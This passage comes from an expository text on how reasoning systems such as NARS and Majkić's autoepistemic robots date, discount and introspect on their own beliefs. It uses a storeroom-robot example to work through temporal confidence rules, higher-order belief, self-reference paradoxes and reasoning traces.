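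NARS stores its dates as clock readings rather than as words like "past" and "future". Temple University's lecture notes *Prediction and Explanation* explain that such words describe an event relative to the present, which keeps changing. NARS does use tenses when it communicates, because its clock counts its own working cycles and the readings would be of little use to anyone else. The storeroom robot would therefore need a way to convert clock time 50 into "last Friday" to give its manager a useful answer.

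An event time can also be an interval. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson et al., 2013) describes AERA, a design for self-improving control systems in which a fact holds within a time interval. The robot could record that the storeroom was locked from 30 to 80, although this would go beyond its evidence because it looked only six times in that period. The interval would cover when the storeroom was locked, so the robot would still need a separate date for its belief.

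### Using a finding about one time at another

Event times stop the robot from treating "unlocked at 20" and "locked at 30" as a contradiction, since the two findings are about different moments. But the robot will often want to use a finding about one closing to reason about another. In Wang's 2010 specification, a truth value about time t₁ can serve for time t₂ if the system multiplies its confidence by a discount factor:

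d = 1 − |t₁ − t₂| / (|t − t₁| + |t − t₂|)

Here t is the time when the system makes the judgment. Suppose that at time 100 the robot uses a finding about time 40, with a confidence of 0.9, to judge whether the storeroom was locked at time 70. The two events are 30 ticks apart, and they lie 60 and 30 ticks in the past. So d = 1 − 30/90 = 2/3, and the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

The formula compares the gap between the events with their distance from the present, so the same gap matters less as both events get older. If the robot made this judgment at time 1000 instead of 100, the confidence would fall only to 0.886. This is plausible up to a point, since people also tend to group together two days from the same week of last year.

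However, the formula fails in the most common cases. When t lies between t₁ and t₂, or equals one of them, the two distances in the denominator add up to the gap in the numerator, so d = 0. Suppose the robot wants to know at 80 whether the storeroom is locked now, and its latest finding is from 70. Then t = t₂, and the finding's confidence drops to zero. The same happens with predictions, because the present always lies between a past finding and a future event. Wang makes an exception when all three times are the same, and sets d to 1. Otherwise the rule preserves some confidence only between two past moments or between two future ones.

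Later versions don't use the current time in the calculation. The projection function in the C version of OpenNARS (2020) takes a truth value, its original time and its target time, and the program uses a fixed decay rate. Hammer and Lofthouse likewise reduce an event's truth value according to its distance in time from the other premise. Under such a rule, the robot's finding from time 70 would still carry some weight as evidence at time 80.

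Methods differ in how fast they lower confidence over time. Afravi and Kreinovich, in *How Do Degrees of Confidence Change with Time?*, note that current confidence should increase with the original confidence and decrease with time, but that many functions satisfy both conditions. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running language-model agents, halves a fact's confidence every 30 days by default. In an example from *Temporal Reasoning About Uncertain Worlds* (2013), the evidence that a gun is loaded declines linearly to zero over a month. Hahm's version has a decay setting of 0.95, which the table below applies once per tick.

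| Rule | Confidence of 0.9 after 30 ticks or days |
|---|---|
| Wang's 2010 rule, with the judgment made 30 ticks after the later event | 0.6 |
| Halving every 30 days | 0.45 |
| Multiplying by 0.95 per tick | 0.19 |
| Straight-line loss over a month | 0 |

None of these rates can be right for every belief, because a finding about a lock goes out of date faster than a finding about a wall. *Temporal Reasoning About Uncertain Worlds* therefore gives different types of fact their own rules for how long they persist.

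*Springdrift* leaves the stored confidence unchanged and calculates the discounted value each time it reads the fact. The robot could use the same method to report both how sure it was at 40 and how much that finding should count now. If it replaced the original number with the discounted one, it could no longer report how sure it had been.

The gun example also shows how information that arrives late can change a belief about the past. At first the program has no record that anyone loaded the gun, and it finds no evidence that the victim died. When someone adds a record that the gun was loaded before the shot, the program recalculates and concludes that the victim might have died. Its belief about the outcome of the shot now has a new formation time, though the event time of the shot is the same.

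### From single closings to a general belief

The manager asked what is usual, so the robot also has to turn findings about particular closings into evidence for a statement without a date. Wang's second rule for time does this. It leaves the frequency alone and changes a dated confidence c₀ into

c = c₀/(c₀ + k)

With k = 1, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.9/1.9 = 0.474. Comparing this with the definition of confidence, c = w/(w + k), shows that the rule counts the dated finding as c₀ units of evidence. One closing therefore adds at most one unit of evidence to the robot's belief about closings in general, however sure the robot is about that closing.

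The storeroom calculations so far count each check as exactly one unit. That would require a confidence of 1 in each finding, which NARS never assigns to anything it learns from experience. The Prolog version gives new judgments a default confidence of 0.9. With that value, eight checks add up to 7.2 units, and the robot's confidence in the general statement is 0.878 instead of 0.889.

An example that Patrick Hammer posted in Archbold's *Time Theory* (2022), an online discussion, seems to use both kinds of discount. OpenNARS for Applications received event a at time 1 and event b at time 2, each with a confidence of 0.9, and formed the hypothesis that a leads to b with a confidence of 0.282. Three steps reproduce this number. A decay factor of 0.8 for the one-tick gap reduces the first confidence to 0.72. Wang's formula for induction then gives 0.72 × 0.9 / (0.72 × 0.9 + 1) = 0.393, and the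 rule for timeless beliefs gives 0.393/1.393 = 0.282.

A low starting value is reasonable for a pattern the system has seen once. Hammer adds that a pattern with a long gap can still end up with more confidence than one with a short gap if it recurs often enough for revision to accumulate the evidence.

### When did the robot form its belief?

To date the general belief, the robot needs a rule for when it counts as believing something. Suppose it believes a statement whenever the expectation e is at least 0.75. If each check counts as one unit, the record looks like this:

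| Clock time | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation e | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.786 | 0.8125 | 0.833 |
| Believes it? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The robot formed the belief at 10, lost it at 20 and regained it at 50. "Since when have you believed it?" usually refers to an unbroken period up to the present, so the best short answer is 50. A careful robot would add that it also held the belief briefly after the first check.

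A single date field can't express this, and the NARS creation time is a particularly poor choice. After the check at 80, the creation time would be 80 or slightly later, because that was when the robot last revised the belief. If the robot revises the belief at every closing, the belief will never look older than the most recent closing, even after years of evidence.

The right answer also depends on settings the manager doesn't know about. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot regains the belief at 40, while with 0.8 it doesn't form the belief until 70. If each check counts as 0.9 units, the expectation is 0.737 at 10 and 0.745 at 50, both just under 0.75, and the robot first forms the belief at 60. Small changes in these settings can therefore change the date, so the robot should report the threshold with it.

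The short-lived belief at 10 is odd in any case, since few people would say after one visit that a storeroom is "usually" locked. A designer could avoid this by also requiring a confidence of at least 0.75, which the robot reaches only after three checks. With that requirement and a threshold of 0.75, the robot first forms the belief at 50.

All these dates assume that the robot updated its general belief after every check. NARS doesn't guarantee this, because it has limited time and has to choose which inferences to make. Suppose the robot only stored its findings, and drew the general conclusion when the manager asked at 85. It would have had enough evidence since 50 but held the belief only since 85. If it recalculated its expectations from the eight findings, it would get 50 whether it had drawn the conclusion at 50 or at 85. To tell "I have believed this since 50" from "I could have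 concluded this at 50", the robot needs to have recorded when it drew the conclusion.

### Choosing which dates to keep

A designer can choose among several dates, each of which takes extra memory or reduces accuracy. The answers below assume one unit per check, a threshold of 0.75 and an update after every check.

| What the system keeps | Answer after the check at 80 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first evidence | 10 | Takes little space, but may be earlier than the belief, for example if the first check had found the storeroom unlocked |
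| First crossing of the threshold | 10 | Needs a fixed threshold and hides the loss at 20 |
| Latest crossing of the threshold | 50 | Needs a comparison at every revision and leaves out the earlier period of belief |
| Latest revision | 80 | Needs no extra work in NARS, but dates the latest change in the numbers rather than the belief |
| Full history | 10 to 20, and from 50 on | Grows with every revision, and the system has to search it |

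NARS could find the date of first evidence by looking up the oldest number in the evidential base, if it has kept its inputs and their dates. But when the base exceeds its limit, NARS drops numbers by their position in the merged list rather than their age, so it may drop the oldest.

Only the full history supports every answer in the table, but it can get large. A robot with 10,000 beliefs that each changed ten times a day would add 100,000 entries a day. It could save space by recording only the moments when a belief crosses the threshold, which takes three entries for the storeroom (10, 20 and 50). The designer would then have to fix the threshold in advance, and the robot couldn't say when it had become sure at the 0.8 level.

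Another way to save space is to keep the dated findings and recalculate the rest on request. This works for any threshold, but it reproduces the robot's past beliefs only if the robot also knows the value of k and the rules it was using at the time. It also can't show when the robot drew its conclusions.

*Springdrift* removes old entries from its fast working memory after a set period but never deletes its log files on disk. The same arrangement would suit the storeroom robot, which needs its current belief quickly when deciding whether to check the door but can take longer to search its history when the manager asks about it.

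## Stating beliefs about one's own beliefs

If the storeroom robot keeps a full history, a programmer can find the answer to the manager's question there. But suppose the robot has a rule to recheck any belief more than a month old. To apply the rule, it needs sentences about the beliefs themselves, which ordinary logical languages don't have.

### Turning a statement into an object

In first-order logic, the standard language for writing down facts in AI, a predicate takes the names of objects. For example, Locked(storeroom) is a sentence about the storeroom. A robot can't express its belief in that sentence as Believe(me, Locked(storeroom)), which is ungrammatical because Believe also needs the names of objects and Locked(storeroom) is a sentence. The designer therefore has to give the robot an object that stands for the sentence.

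In NARS, a term normally names a thing or a category, but a statement can also serve as a term. "John knows that soccer balls are round" becomes (John × (soccer ball → round)) → know, which puts the pair of John and the statement under the relation "know". Wang calls this a higher-order statement. The robot can use SELF, the term reserved for the system, to state that it believes the storeroom is locked, written (SELF × (storeroom → locked)) → believe. Storing a higher-order statement doesn't make NARS accept the statement inside it, so NARS can record that John believes something without believing it too.

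The inner and outer statements have separate truth values. After eight checks, the robot's belief about the storeroom has a frequency of 0.875 and a confidence of 0.889. If the robot has looked up this belief once and counts that as one observation, its belief that it holds the belief has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. Looking up the belief again would raise this second confidence but teach the robot nothing more about the storeroom.

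Another method is to quote the sentence. Believe(me, "Locked(storeroom)") is grammatical because a quoted sentence is a string of symbols, and a string is an object. Researchers at the American company BBN took this approach in a 1983 report on belief and introspection, which treats beliefs as sentences held in memory. Such a program checks whether it believes something by searching its memory for the string.

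Majkić represents a believed sentence by its meaning instead of its wording. His intensional logic adds an abstraction operator, written here as angle brackets, to first-order logic. The operator turns the sentence φ into the term ⟨φ⟩, meaning "that φ", so "x believes that φ" is an ordinary formula, Believe(x, ⟨φ⟩).

| Method | "I believe the storeroom is locked" | Object of the belief |
|---|---|---|
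| NARS | (SELF × (storeroom → locked)) → believe | A statement used as a term |
| Quotation | Believe(me, "Locked(storeroom)") | A string of symbols |
| Majkić's logic | Believe(me, ⟨Locked(storeroom)⟩) | A meaning |

All three methods must allow for a believer who accepts one description of a situation but not another. If the storeroom is also room 12, a robot that doesn't know this can believe that the storeroom is locked without believing that room 12 is locked. Quotation separates these two beliefs because the strings differ, but for the same reason it separates "the storeroom is locked" from its Italian translation, even though a bilingual robot that believes one should believe the other. In Majkić's logic, sentences from different languages can share a meaning, while "has been sold" and "has been bought" remain different concepts even though they apply to the same things.

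### The Know predicate

Majkić (2022), in *Strong-AI Autoepistemic Robots Build on Intensional First Order Logic*, uses this operator to define a predicate with three places:

Know(time, knower, ⟨p⟩)

The time in a Know statement can be "in past", "in present" or "in future", and Majkić treats knowledge in the future as hypothetical. When the knower is the robot, he writes "me" or "I", which names the main program that coordinates all the others. For example, Know(in present, me, ⟨See(me, blue)⟩) means "I know that I see blue".

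Three axioms govern the predicate. Majkić adapts them from autoepistemic logic, a logic for reasoning about one's own beliefs. In simplified notation, with t for the time and x for the knower, they are:

- **Truth:** Know(t, x, ⟨p⟩) ⇒ p
- **Distribution:** if Know(t, x, ⟨p⟩) and Know(t, x, ⟨p ⇒ q⟩), then Know(t, x, ⟨q⟩)
- **Introspection:** Know(t, x, ⟨p⟩) ⇒ Know(t, x, ⟨Know(t, x, ⟨p⟩)⟩)

Majkić's own example is a robot that searches a collection of video clips, but the steps are similar for the storeroom:

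1. The manager orders a check at clock time 80. While the robot's vision process runs, the robot records Know(in present, me, ⟨I am checking the storeroom⟩).
2. The process finds the storeroom locked. Majkić has a second form of the truth axiom that turns the results of a process into known facts, so the robot now knows that the storeroom is locked at 80.
3. The robot also knows that it has found the storeroom locked at seven of eight closings, and that a room locked that often is usually locked. By distribution, it knows that the storeroom is usually locked.
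4. By the truth axiom, it can use "the storeroom is usually locked" as a plain fact, for instance when deciding whether to send a guard.
5. By introspection, it knows that it knows this, so it can report the state of its own knowledge to the manager.

The robot creates a Know fact only for an internal process it is attending to or a conclusion it has deliberately drawn. It may have started the process because of a human command or as part of a plan. New facts go into temporary memory, and a background process later moves them to permanent memory.

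These robots are a formal proposal, which Majkić supports with definitions, proofs and worked examples rather than results from a working robot. He calls the method a theoretical and philosophical contribution. In April 2026 he still listed implementing symbol grounding, the link between the robot's words and its senses, as future work.

### Mistaken beliefs

The truth axiom fits the ordinary meaning of "know", since nobody can know something false. But a robot can't tell which of its beliefs are knowledge just by inspecting them. If its sensor has jammed, the robot will record Know(in present, me, ⟨the storeroom is locked⟩) while the storeroom is open, and will then use the truth axiom to conclude falsely that the storeroom is locked.

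Majkić (2026), in *Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Many-sorted Intensional FOL*, accepts a weaker reading of "true", on which the axiom requires that whatever the robot knows belong to its "internal truth model". On this reading, the robot with the jammed sensor satisfies the axiom, and Know behaves like a predicate for belief.

This works only for the present. After the check at 10, the robot believed the storeroom was usually locked, and at 20 it gave up that belief. If it records the change as Know(in past, me, ⟨the storeroom is usually locked⟩), it can conclude that the storeroom is usually locked, because the 2022 version of the truth axiom applies whatever the time value is. It therefore can't use Know to say "I used to believe this, but I was wrong".

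The obvious fix is to add a separate predicate, Believe, without the truth axiom. Majkić notes that his method also covers belief, obligation, hope and desire if each has its own predicate and suitable axioms, but he does not specify the axioms for belief.

The introspection axiom has a similar gap. It uses the same time value in its inner and outer statements, so the robot can derive "I knew that I knew p" from "I knew p". To answer the manager, the robot needs to know now what it believed then, which has the form Know(in present, me, ⟨Believe(in past, me, ⟨p⟩)⟩). No axiom provides this, so the robot has to get it from memory.

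Majkić (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption*, rebuilds the system on Belnap's four truth values, and "I know that p" always has the same truth value as p. The three axioms then hold automatically. For example, the truth axiom is an implication whose two sides have the same value, and any such implication is true.

If p has the value "unknown", then so do "I know that p" and its negation, because negating "unknown" gives "unknown". The robot therefore can't express "I don't know whether p" by negating "I know that p". Majkić provides a different formula, which is true exactly when Know(in present, me, ⟨p⟩) has the value "unknown".

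The rule that links the two values also does not depend on the time or the knower. This causes no problem in Majkić's use of the rule, which covers only what the robot itself knows at present. If a designer applied the same rule to the past, the robot would report that it had always known whatever it knows now.

The four-valued system also handles changes of mind poorly. A basic fact can only go from unknown to true or false, and from either of those to "inconsistent", where it stays. If the robot stored "the storeroom is usually locked" as a basic fact, it couldn't record that it lost the belief at 20 and regained it at 50. Majkić nevertheless lists belief revision among these robots' abilities.

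### Dates and strengths

With only three time values, the robot can say that it believed something in the past, but not that it has believed it since clock time 50. In the 2022 paper, Majkić adds a timestamp to every predicate except Know when the robot moves a fact into permanent memory. The timestamp is a record time, since it gives the moment of the move. Yet Majkić translates the result for the video robot as "I know that I have found at τ the videoclip", which treats the timestamp τ as the time of the discovery. If the storeroom robot found the door locked at 80 and moved that fact to permanent memory at 95, it would tell the manager that it had found the door locked at 95.

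The July 2026 paper allows finer dates. Predicates for events can include a calendar time as precise as the designer chooses, such as a year, a day or an hour. The robot could therefore state that the storeroom was locked at closing on a particular day. But this is still the time of the event, and Majkić keeps the same three values for Know.

A designer could close the gap by giving the belief predicate a clock time or an interval, as in Believe(50 to now, me, ⟨the storeroom is usually locked⟩). NARS already has the necessary parts, since its statements about events can have a happening time and being in a state of belief can count as an event. The robot could then give its higher-order statement the time 50, whatever time the inner statement has. In the terms used for Alice's calendar, the event time of "I believe p" is the period during which the system believes p, which starts at p's formation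 time. The second-order belief has its own formation time, which might be 85 if the robot first thought about the matter when the manager asked.

A second-order statement can also include the strength of a belief. The July 2026 paper adds a predicate for the probability that a statement has a given truth value. The robot could use it to state "I know that the probability that the storeroom is locked tonight is 0.8". The predicate is useful only for statements whose truth value the robot doesn't know, since Majkić requires anything the robot knows to have a probability of 1.

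The source of the 0.8 is less clear. Majkić chooses the probabilities by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most even distribution that fits the constraints. If the only constraint is that known facts keep a probability of 1, each of the four truth values gets a probability of 1/4 for tonight's closing. The robot would give "locked" a probability of 0.25 whether it had found the storeroom locked at seven closings in eight or at one in eight. To learn from its checks, it would need a further constraint based on their results.

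### Consequences the robot hasn't worked out

Many logics of knowledge have a flaw called logical omniscience, in which an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. For example, an agent that knew a 600-digit number and the rules of arithmetic would also know the number's prime factors, though finding them might take a computer impractically long.

The flaw comes from combining the distribution axiom with the necessitation rule, under which the agent knows every statement provable in the logic. Suppose q follows from p, so that p ⇒ q is provable. The agent then knows p ⇒ q by necessitation. If it also knows p, it knows q by distribution, regardless of how much time or effort it would take to derive q.

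Programs that quote sentences can avoid this completely by counting a sentence as a belief only if that exact string is in memory. But that is too strict, since a program that has stored "the door is locked and the window is shut" would not believe "the window is shut and the door is locked". A sensible compromise is to count as a belief whatever the program can derive within a fixed number of steps, though its beliefs then depend on that number.

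NARS avoids omniscience because a conclusion becomes a belief only after the system derives it. The storeroom robot, for example, drew no general conclusion until the manager asked.

Majkić leaves out necessitation because his robots get their knowledge from experience and from deductions they have carried out. He also distinguishes between meanings, so a robot might know that a triangle is equilateral without knowing that it is equiangular, though every equilateral triangle is. He treats the two meanings as separate objects that the robot has to connect by an inference.

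How well this works depends on how one reads the distribution axiom. If the axiom only permits the robot to infer q, the robot may not have done so yet. If it describes what the robot knows at every moment, then as soon as the robot knows that the triangle is equilateral and that equilateral triangles are equiangular, it also knows that the triangle is equiangular. The four-valued version follows the second reading. When p and p ⇒ q are both true in that system, q must be true, and "I know that q" has the same value as q. The robot therefore counts as knowing q even if it has never considered q. The same holds for a chain of known implications of any length.

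The introspection axiom raises a similar problem. A robot that knows p and applies the axiom without limit will infer that it knows p, that it knows that it knows p, and so on. A real robot would have to stop somewhere, most simply by applying the axiom only when needed to answer a question.

### The sentence on the whiteboard

Once a robot can talk about its own knowledge, it can meet a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose the manager writes on a whiteboard: "The robot does not know that the sentence on this whiteboard is true." Call this sentence D. It is true exactly when the robot doesn't know it. The philosopher and logician Richard Montague published a result in 1963 which shows that such sentences make axioms like Majkić's contradictory. In terms of the whiteboard, the argument goes as follows:

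1. Suppose the robot knows D. By the truth axiom, D is true.
2. But if D is true, the robot doesn't know it, which contradicts the supposition. So the robot doesn't know D.
3. D is true exactly when the robot doesn't know it, so D is true.
4. The robot can follow this reasoning too. It has now proved D, so it knows D, which contradicts step 2.

A sentence can refer to itself without a whiteboard. If a language can express basic arithmetic, logicians can assign a code number to each of its sentences and then construct a sentence that refers to itself through its own number.

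Step 4 depends on necessitation, which Majkić leaves out. But his robot saves its conclusions as Know facts. If the 2022 version, which has only two truth values, could express D and carried out steps 1 to 3, it would store D as a Know fact and contradict itself.

The philosopher Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that a similar problem arises for a robot with fallible beliefs, even though the truth axiom used in step 1 doesn't hold for such beliefs. Let E be the sentence "The robot does not believe the sentence on this whiteboard", and suppose the robot trusts its own beliefs, draws the obvious conclusions from them and notices what it believes.

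1. The robot believes that if it believes E, then E is true, because it trusts its beliefs.
2. It has read the whiteboard, so it believes that E is true exactly when it doesn't believe E.
3. From these two beliefs, it concludes that if it believes E, then it doesn't believe E. So it believes that it doesn't believe E.
4. By step 2, that is the condition for E to be true. So it now believes E.
5. By introspection, it believes that it believes E, which contradicts its belief from step 3.

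Montague's argument makes the theory about the robot contradictory. In Thomason's argument, the theory remains consistent but the robot's beliefs contradict each other, so in classical logic the robot would believe every statement.

A robot can block this proof by admitting that some of its beliefs may be false, since it then can't justify step 1. This admission is sensible anyway for a robot whose sensors can jam. But the defence is incomplete, because a similar contradiction follows if one keeps necessitation and replaces self-trust with the assumption that the robot's beliefs never conflict.

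### Ways to avoid the paradox

A designer can restrict the language to exclude such sentences, for example by sorting sentences into levels. Sentences about the storeroom are at level 0, sentences about beliefs in level 0 sentences are at level 1, and so on. D would have to be at a higher level than itself, so the language can't include it. The storeroom robot would need only a few levels, since "I know that I believed the storeroom was usually locked" is at level 2. But it could no longer use "some of my beliefs are wrong" to refer to all its beliefs, because that sentence would cover only beliefs in sentences at lower levels.

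Another restriction is to treat "I know that" as an operator, a symbol like "not" that goes in front of a sentence, instead of as a predicate that applies to objects. Standard logics of knowledge do this. An operator can't apply to "the sentence on this whiteboard", so D can't arise. However, the robot can then no longer sort or count statements as objects, so it would have trouble with a question such as "which of my beliefs did I form before clock time 50?".

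Majkić keeps the predicate and relies on the four truth values. He discusses the Liar, a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. The Liar leads to a contradiction if true and false are the only values, but with four values the negation of "inconsistent" is "inconsistent", so the Liar can have that value without contradiction. "Unknown" would also work, and Majkić uses it for a related sentence about what arithmetic can prove. He doesn't discuss Montague's or Thomason's argument, but the same solution works for D in his system, because "I know that D" and D have the same value.

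Majkić doesn't expect robots to discover paradoxes for themselves, so people would have to give them the known ones, already assigned the value "inconsistent". A new paradox that a robot came across would not come with that label.

Four truth values don't solve a stronger version of the Liar. For each truth value, Majkić's language has a formula that is true if a given sentence has that value and false if it doesn't. The same coding by numbers should therefore produce a sentence that is false if it has the value "true" and true if it has any of the other three values. No value is consistent with this, so the designer would still have to restrict the language.

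NARS avoids the paradox by tying truth values to evidence. No observation counts for or against D, so the system has no evidence about it and its confidence in D is zero. Zero confidence is also consistent with the self-reference. In NARS, negating a statement swaps its positive and negative evidence, which changes its frequency from f to 1 − f and leaves its confidence unchanged. A statement equivalent to its own negation must therefore have either a frequency of exactly 0.5 or no evidence. These two cases roughly correspond to Belnap's "inconsistent" and "unknown".

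But the confidence won't always be zero. If the manager typed D into the system as a fact, NARS would treat it like any other input and might give it a starting confidence of 0.9. Reasoning about D could then produce evidence against it, leaving the system with conflicting judgments about D. The conflict would not spread to everything else, because NARS draws conclusions only from premises that share a term, so a sentence about the whiteboard would not change its beliefs about the storeroom.

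## Recording the system's own reasoning as it happens

A language for second-order beliefs lets the storeroom robot say "I have believed since 50 that the storeroom is usually locked", but the robot needs a trace, a stored record of its own reasoning steps in time order, to check whether that is true. The eight findings aren't enough, because they show only what the robot could have concluded at 50. The trace is the intellectual half of McCarthy's journal. NARS gets its trace by observing its own reasoning in much the same way as it observes the outside world.

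### Internal experience in NARS

In NARS, "experience" means the stream of sentences that the system receives, together with the time between them. Some sentences come from outside, such as those a manager types. A robot might also have sensors that report a low battery or a damaged part in its own body. In their 2018 paper on the self in NARS, Wang and colleagues add a channel for the system's own mind and call what arrives through it "internal experience."

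NARS works in short cycles. In each one, it picks a concept, which holds what the system has stored about one term, such as "storeroom". From that concept it picks a task, such as a question or a new finding, and a relevant belief. It applies its inference rules to the pair and derives new tasks. During the cycle, the system senses which concept it selected and which task it derived from which. It can reason with these events as it would with a report from a camera, and later use them to answer questions such as "What have you been thinking about?" and "Where does that conclusion come from?"

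NARS also attaches a time-stamp to each event, according to the lecture notes *NARS as an AGI*. If the storeroom robot drew its general conclusion only when the manager asked at 85, its internal experience could include a derivation dated 85. That entry would stop the robot from claiming it had held the belief since 50.

Such entries are hard to reconstruct later, because NARS makes its selections partly at random. It is more likely to select high-priority concepts, but it sometimes selects low-priority ones. The findings alone therefore don't determine which conclusions the system drew, or when. An exact rerun would reproduce this history. In their design for OpenNARS 3.1.0, Wang and colleagues recommend a version that does one thing at a time, so that engineers can debug it by repeating a run from the same starting memory and the same complete input. But a working robot could hardly repeat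 its entire run each time the manager asked a question.

### How records get lost

In OpenNARS 3.1.0, records of mental events and newly derived tasks first enter a small short-term store called the internal-experience buffer. The system moves some of them to a second buffer, where they mix with outside input, and then into its main memory.

Many records won't get that far. Each buffer has a time limit, by default twice the length of what the system counts as "now". If "now" lasted five cycles, a record that the system didn't select within ten would disappear. A full buffer also drops its lowest-priority record. Wang and colleagues suggest a longer time limit for the second buffer, because it has to connect events from different channels.

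These limits follow from NARS's assumption that time and memory are always scarce. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online text about the theory behind NARS, acknowledges that a system can't detect everything that happens in it, and usually doesn't have the resources to record everything it does detect. So if the storeroom robot finds no record of a conclusion at 50, it may have drawn none, or it may have drawn one and lost the record.

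The surviving records can still mislead the system. NARS looks for patterns in time among its internal events, as it does among external ones. If the thought "a guard should go" regularly comes before a guard goes, the system will come to believe that the thought causes the action. Wang and colleagues suggest that a system's whole notion of causation may start from such patterns.

One of their published runs with OpenNARS shows how this kind of learning can go wrong. They told the system that Michael had sold a car and then that Michael was rich. The system derived that people who sell a car get rich, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.31. When they gave it the goal of being rich, it derived the goal of selling a car. Contrary evidence would gradually correct this belief, as it would any other in NARS. But a robot that learns about its own mind this way could also form a wrong belief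 about why it acted, much like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments.

### Mental operations

Observing its own reasoning doesn't allow a system to change it. For that, NARS has mental operations, which are actions that the system performs on its own mind. Wang and colleagues describe several groups:

- **Generating a task:** Inference in NARS normally turns judgments into further judgments and goals into further goals. A mental operation can cross between types, so that the judgment "It is cold" triggers the goal "Close the window!"
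- **Lowering confidence:** The system can doubt a belief by reducing its confidence, which new evidence never does.
- **Activating a concept:** The system can raise the priority of a concept without any new input about it, and so turn its attention to that concept deliberately.

A robot that discovered its sensor had jammed at 30 would need the second operation, because it would have no new finding about the storeroom but should no longer hold its belief with 0.889 confidence.

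The 2018 paper includes this operation in the design at that time, but two years later Wang and colleagues list "doubt" and "hesitate" only as proposals. No existing mechanism in NARS does this. Revision adds evidence, forgetting affects how easily the system can reach a belief, and the discount for time applies only when the system uses a finding about one moment to judge another. One idea is to penalize contradictory judgments when the system combines them.

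The 2020 design connects each mental operation to a routine in the program, and the connection works in both directions. If the system adopts the operation as a goal, the program runs the routine. If the routine runs for some other reason, the program puts a record of it in the internal-experience buffer. The main operations include:

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Believe, want, wonder | Sends a judgment, goal or question to memory with a high priority |
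| Remind | Activates a concept |
| Observe | Runs one working cycle on a chosen channel |
| Feel | Reads a measure of the system's overall state, such as its satisfaction or how busy it is |
| Doubt, hesitate (proposed) | Lowers confidence in a belief or desire |

"Believe" matters most for the manager's question because its routine is the one memory uses to accept a judgment. When the robot accepts the judgment that the storeroom is usually locked, it can therefore get a dated record that says "I believe that the storeroom is usually locked". This second-order belief comes from an event inside the system, so no axiom has to supply it.

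The record still doesn't give the manager a simple answer. Each revision produces a new judgment, so eight checks could leave eight recorded judgments, and the robot would have to find the one at which its belief became strong enough. It may not have the numbers to do this. *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes mental operations that handle truth values in relative terms such as "high" and "low", which are too coarse to identify a date that shifts with small changes in the threshold.

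Recording beliefs could also start the same endless series as Majkić's introspection axiom, because each record of a belief is itself a judgment, which the system could record in turn. In the 2018 version, the system records that it is wondering about a question only if the question's priority is high enough. A similar threshold for beliefs would end the series early, and so would the limits on the buffers.

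### The run about cats

The best-known published demonstration of part of this mechanism is a short OpenNARS run. Wang and colleagues typed in "I wonder whether cats are animals", which in the notation used earlier is (SELF × (cat → animal)) → wonder. They then asked "What am I?" (SELF → ?). The system answered that it was somebody who wonders whether cats are animals, with f = 1.00 and c = 0.90.

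To produce this answer, the system rearranged the sentence. The original relates SELF to a statement through "wonder". The rearranged version puts SELF in the category of things that wonder whether cats are animals, which is the form needed to answer the question. The two versions mean the same thing, so the truth value didn't change.

The numbers are the default values that OpenNARS gives to any judgment typed in without a truth value. A confidence of 0.90 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the system's reports about itself are right. The run shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how accurate the reports are.

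It also leaves out the step that would make the answer introspective. Normally the question "Are cats animals?" would produce the wondering event, provided its priority was high enough. Here the researchers supplied the event, and the system would have given the same answer even if it had never considered the question. In that respect the system is like Kate, who accepted her therapist's word about her own feelings.

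The published version doesn't show a date either, because Wang and colleagues removed the tenses to keep their examples simple. Without a tense, it reads like a permanent trait of the system. Answering "since when?" would require the time of the original event.

Another run comes closer to introspection. The researchers gave the system the goal of not getting hurt and told it that a wolf was close. After the system ran away, they told it that it had not been hurt and gave it the goal of feeling how satisfied it was. The operation read an internal measure and returned "I am satisfied" with a frequency of 0.65 and a confidence of 0.90. Nobody had typed in the 0.65, so this report did depend on the system's internal state.

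When the researchers asked the system how it could be satisfied, it answered that running away from a close wolf made it satisfied, with a frequency of 0.59 and a confidence of 0.40. With k = 1, that confidence corresponds to about two-thirds of one observation. The low confidence is appropriate because the system had read its satisfaction directly but had to infer the cause from a single episode.

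Wang and colleagues regard mental operations as the only kind of operation that every version of NARS needs, but not all work on NARS covers them. *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a programming language for NARS agents, lists nine levels of the logic but doesn't address the ninth, self-monitoring and introspection.

### Other systems that remember their thoughts

Nolte and colleagues looked for every cognitive architecture that keeps records of its own reasoning. They searched 16 databases for papers that mentioned cognitive architectures or agents along with metacognition, monitoring or traces. The search returned 5,689 results. After duplicates were removed, five of the researchers screened the remaining 5,320 over about eight months, and 101 reports qualified.

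The exact number of architectures is uncertain, because the abstract gives 36, the main text gives 37 (28 named and nine unnamed), and the concluding discussion gives 35. The review may also have missed some systems, since only one person screened each record and the publications go up to 2023.

The review requires that a system place its thoughts in time, which excludes even GLAIR, an architecture that can represent and reason about beliefs about itself and learn from its own reasoning. For example, if GLAIR knows that "ancestor" is a transitive relation and has a general rule for transitive relations, it can use the two together and then store the shortcut that if x is an ancestor of y and y is an ancestor of z, then x is an ancestor of z. The next time, it needs only this one rule instead of two.

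Nolte and colleagues excluded GLAIR because, as they understand it, these shortcuts have no temporal character. A shortcut preserves the result of earlier reasoning but doesn't record when that reasoning took place. A system can therefore have beliefs about itself and benefit from its past thinking without being able to tell how long it has held those beliefs.

Over 85% of the named systems that qualified had a reported working implementation, compared with only 30% of the unnamed ones. The first figure is generous because it counts an architecture as implemented if any of its papers reports code, even though some ideas in the other papers may never have been run.

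Only 16.2% of the architectures reused and extended the metacognitive parts of an earlier one. The designers also used different names for their records, such as traces, self-models, histories and mental states. But they all had to decide what to record and which part of the system should examine the records.

### What goes into a trace

A typical entry describes a mental event, such as an inference or a memory retrieval, and its inputs and outputs. Four of the architectures also record how confident the system was at the time, and a few record the justification for a decision.

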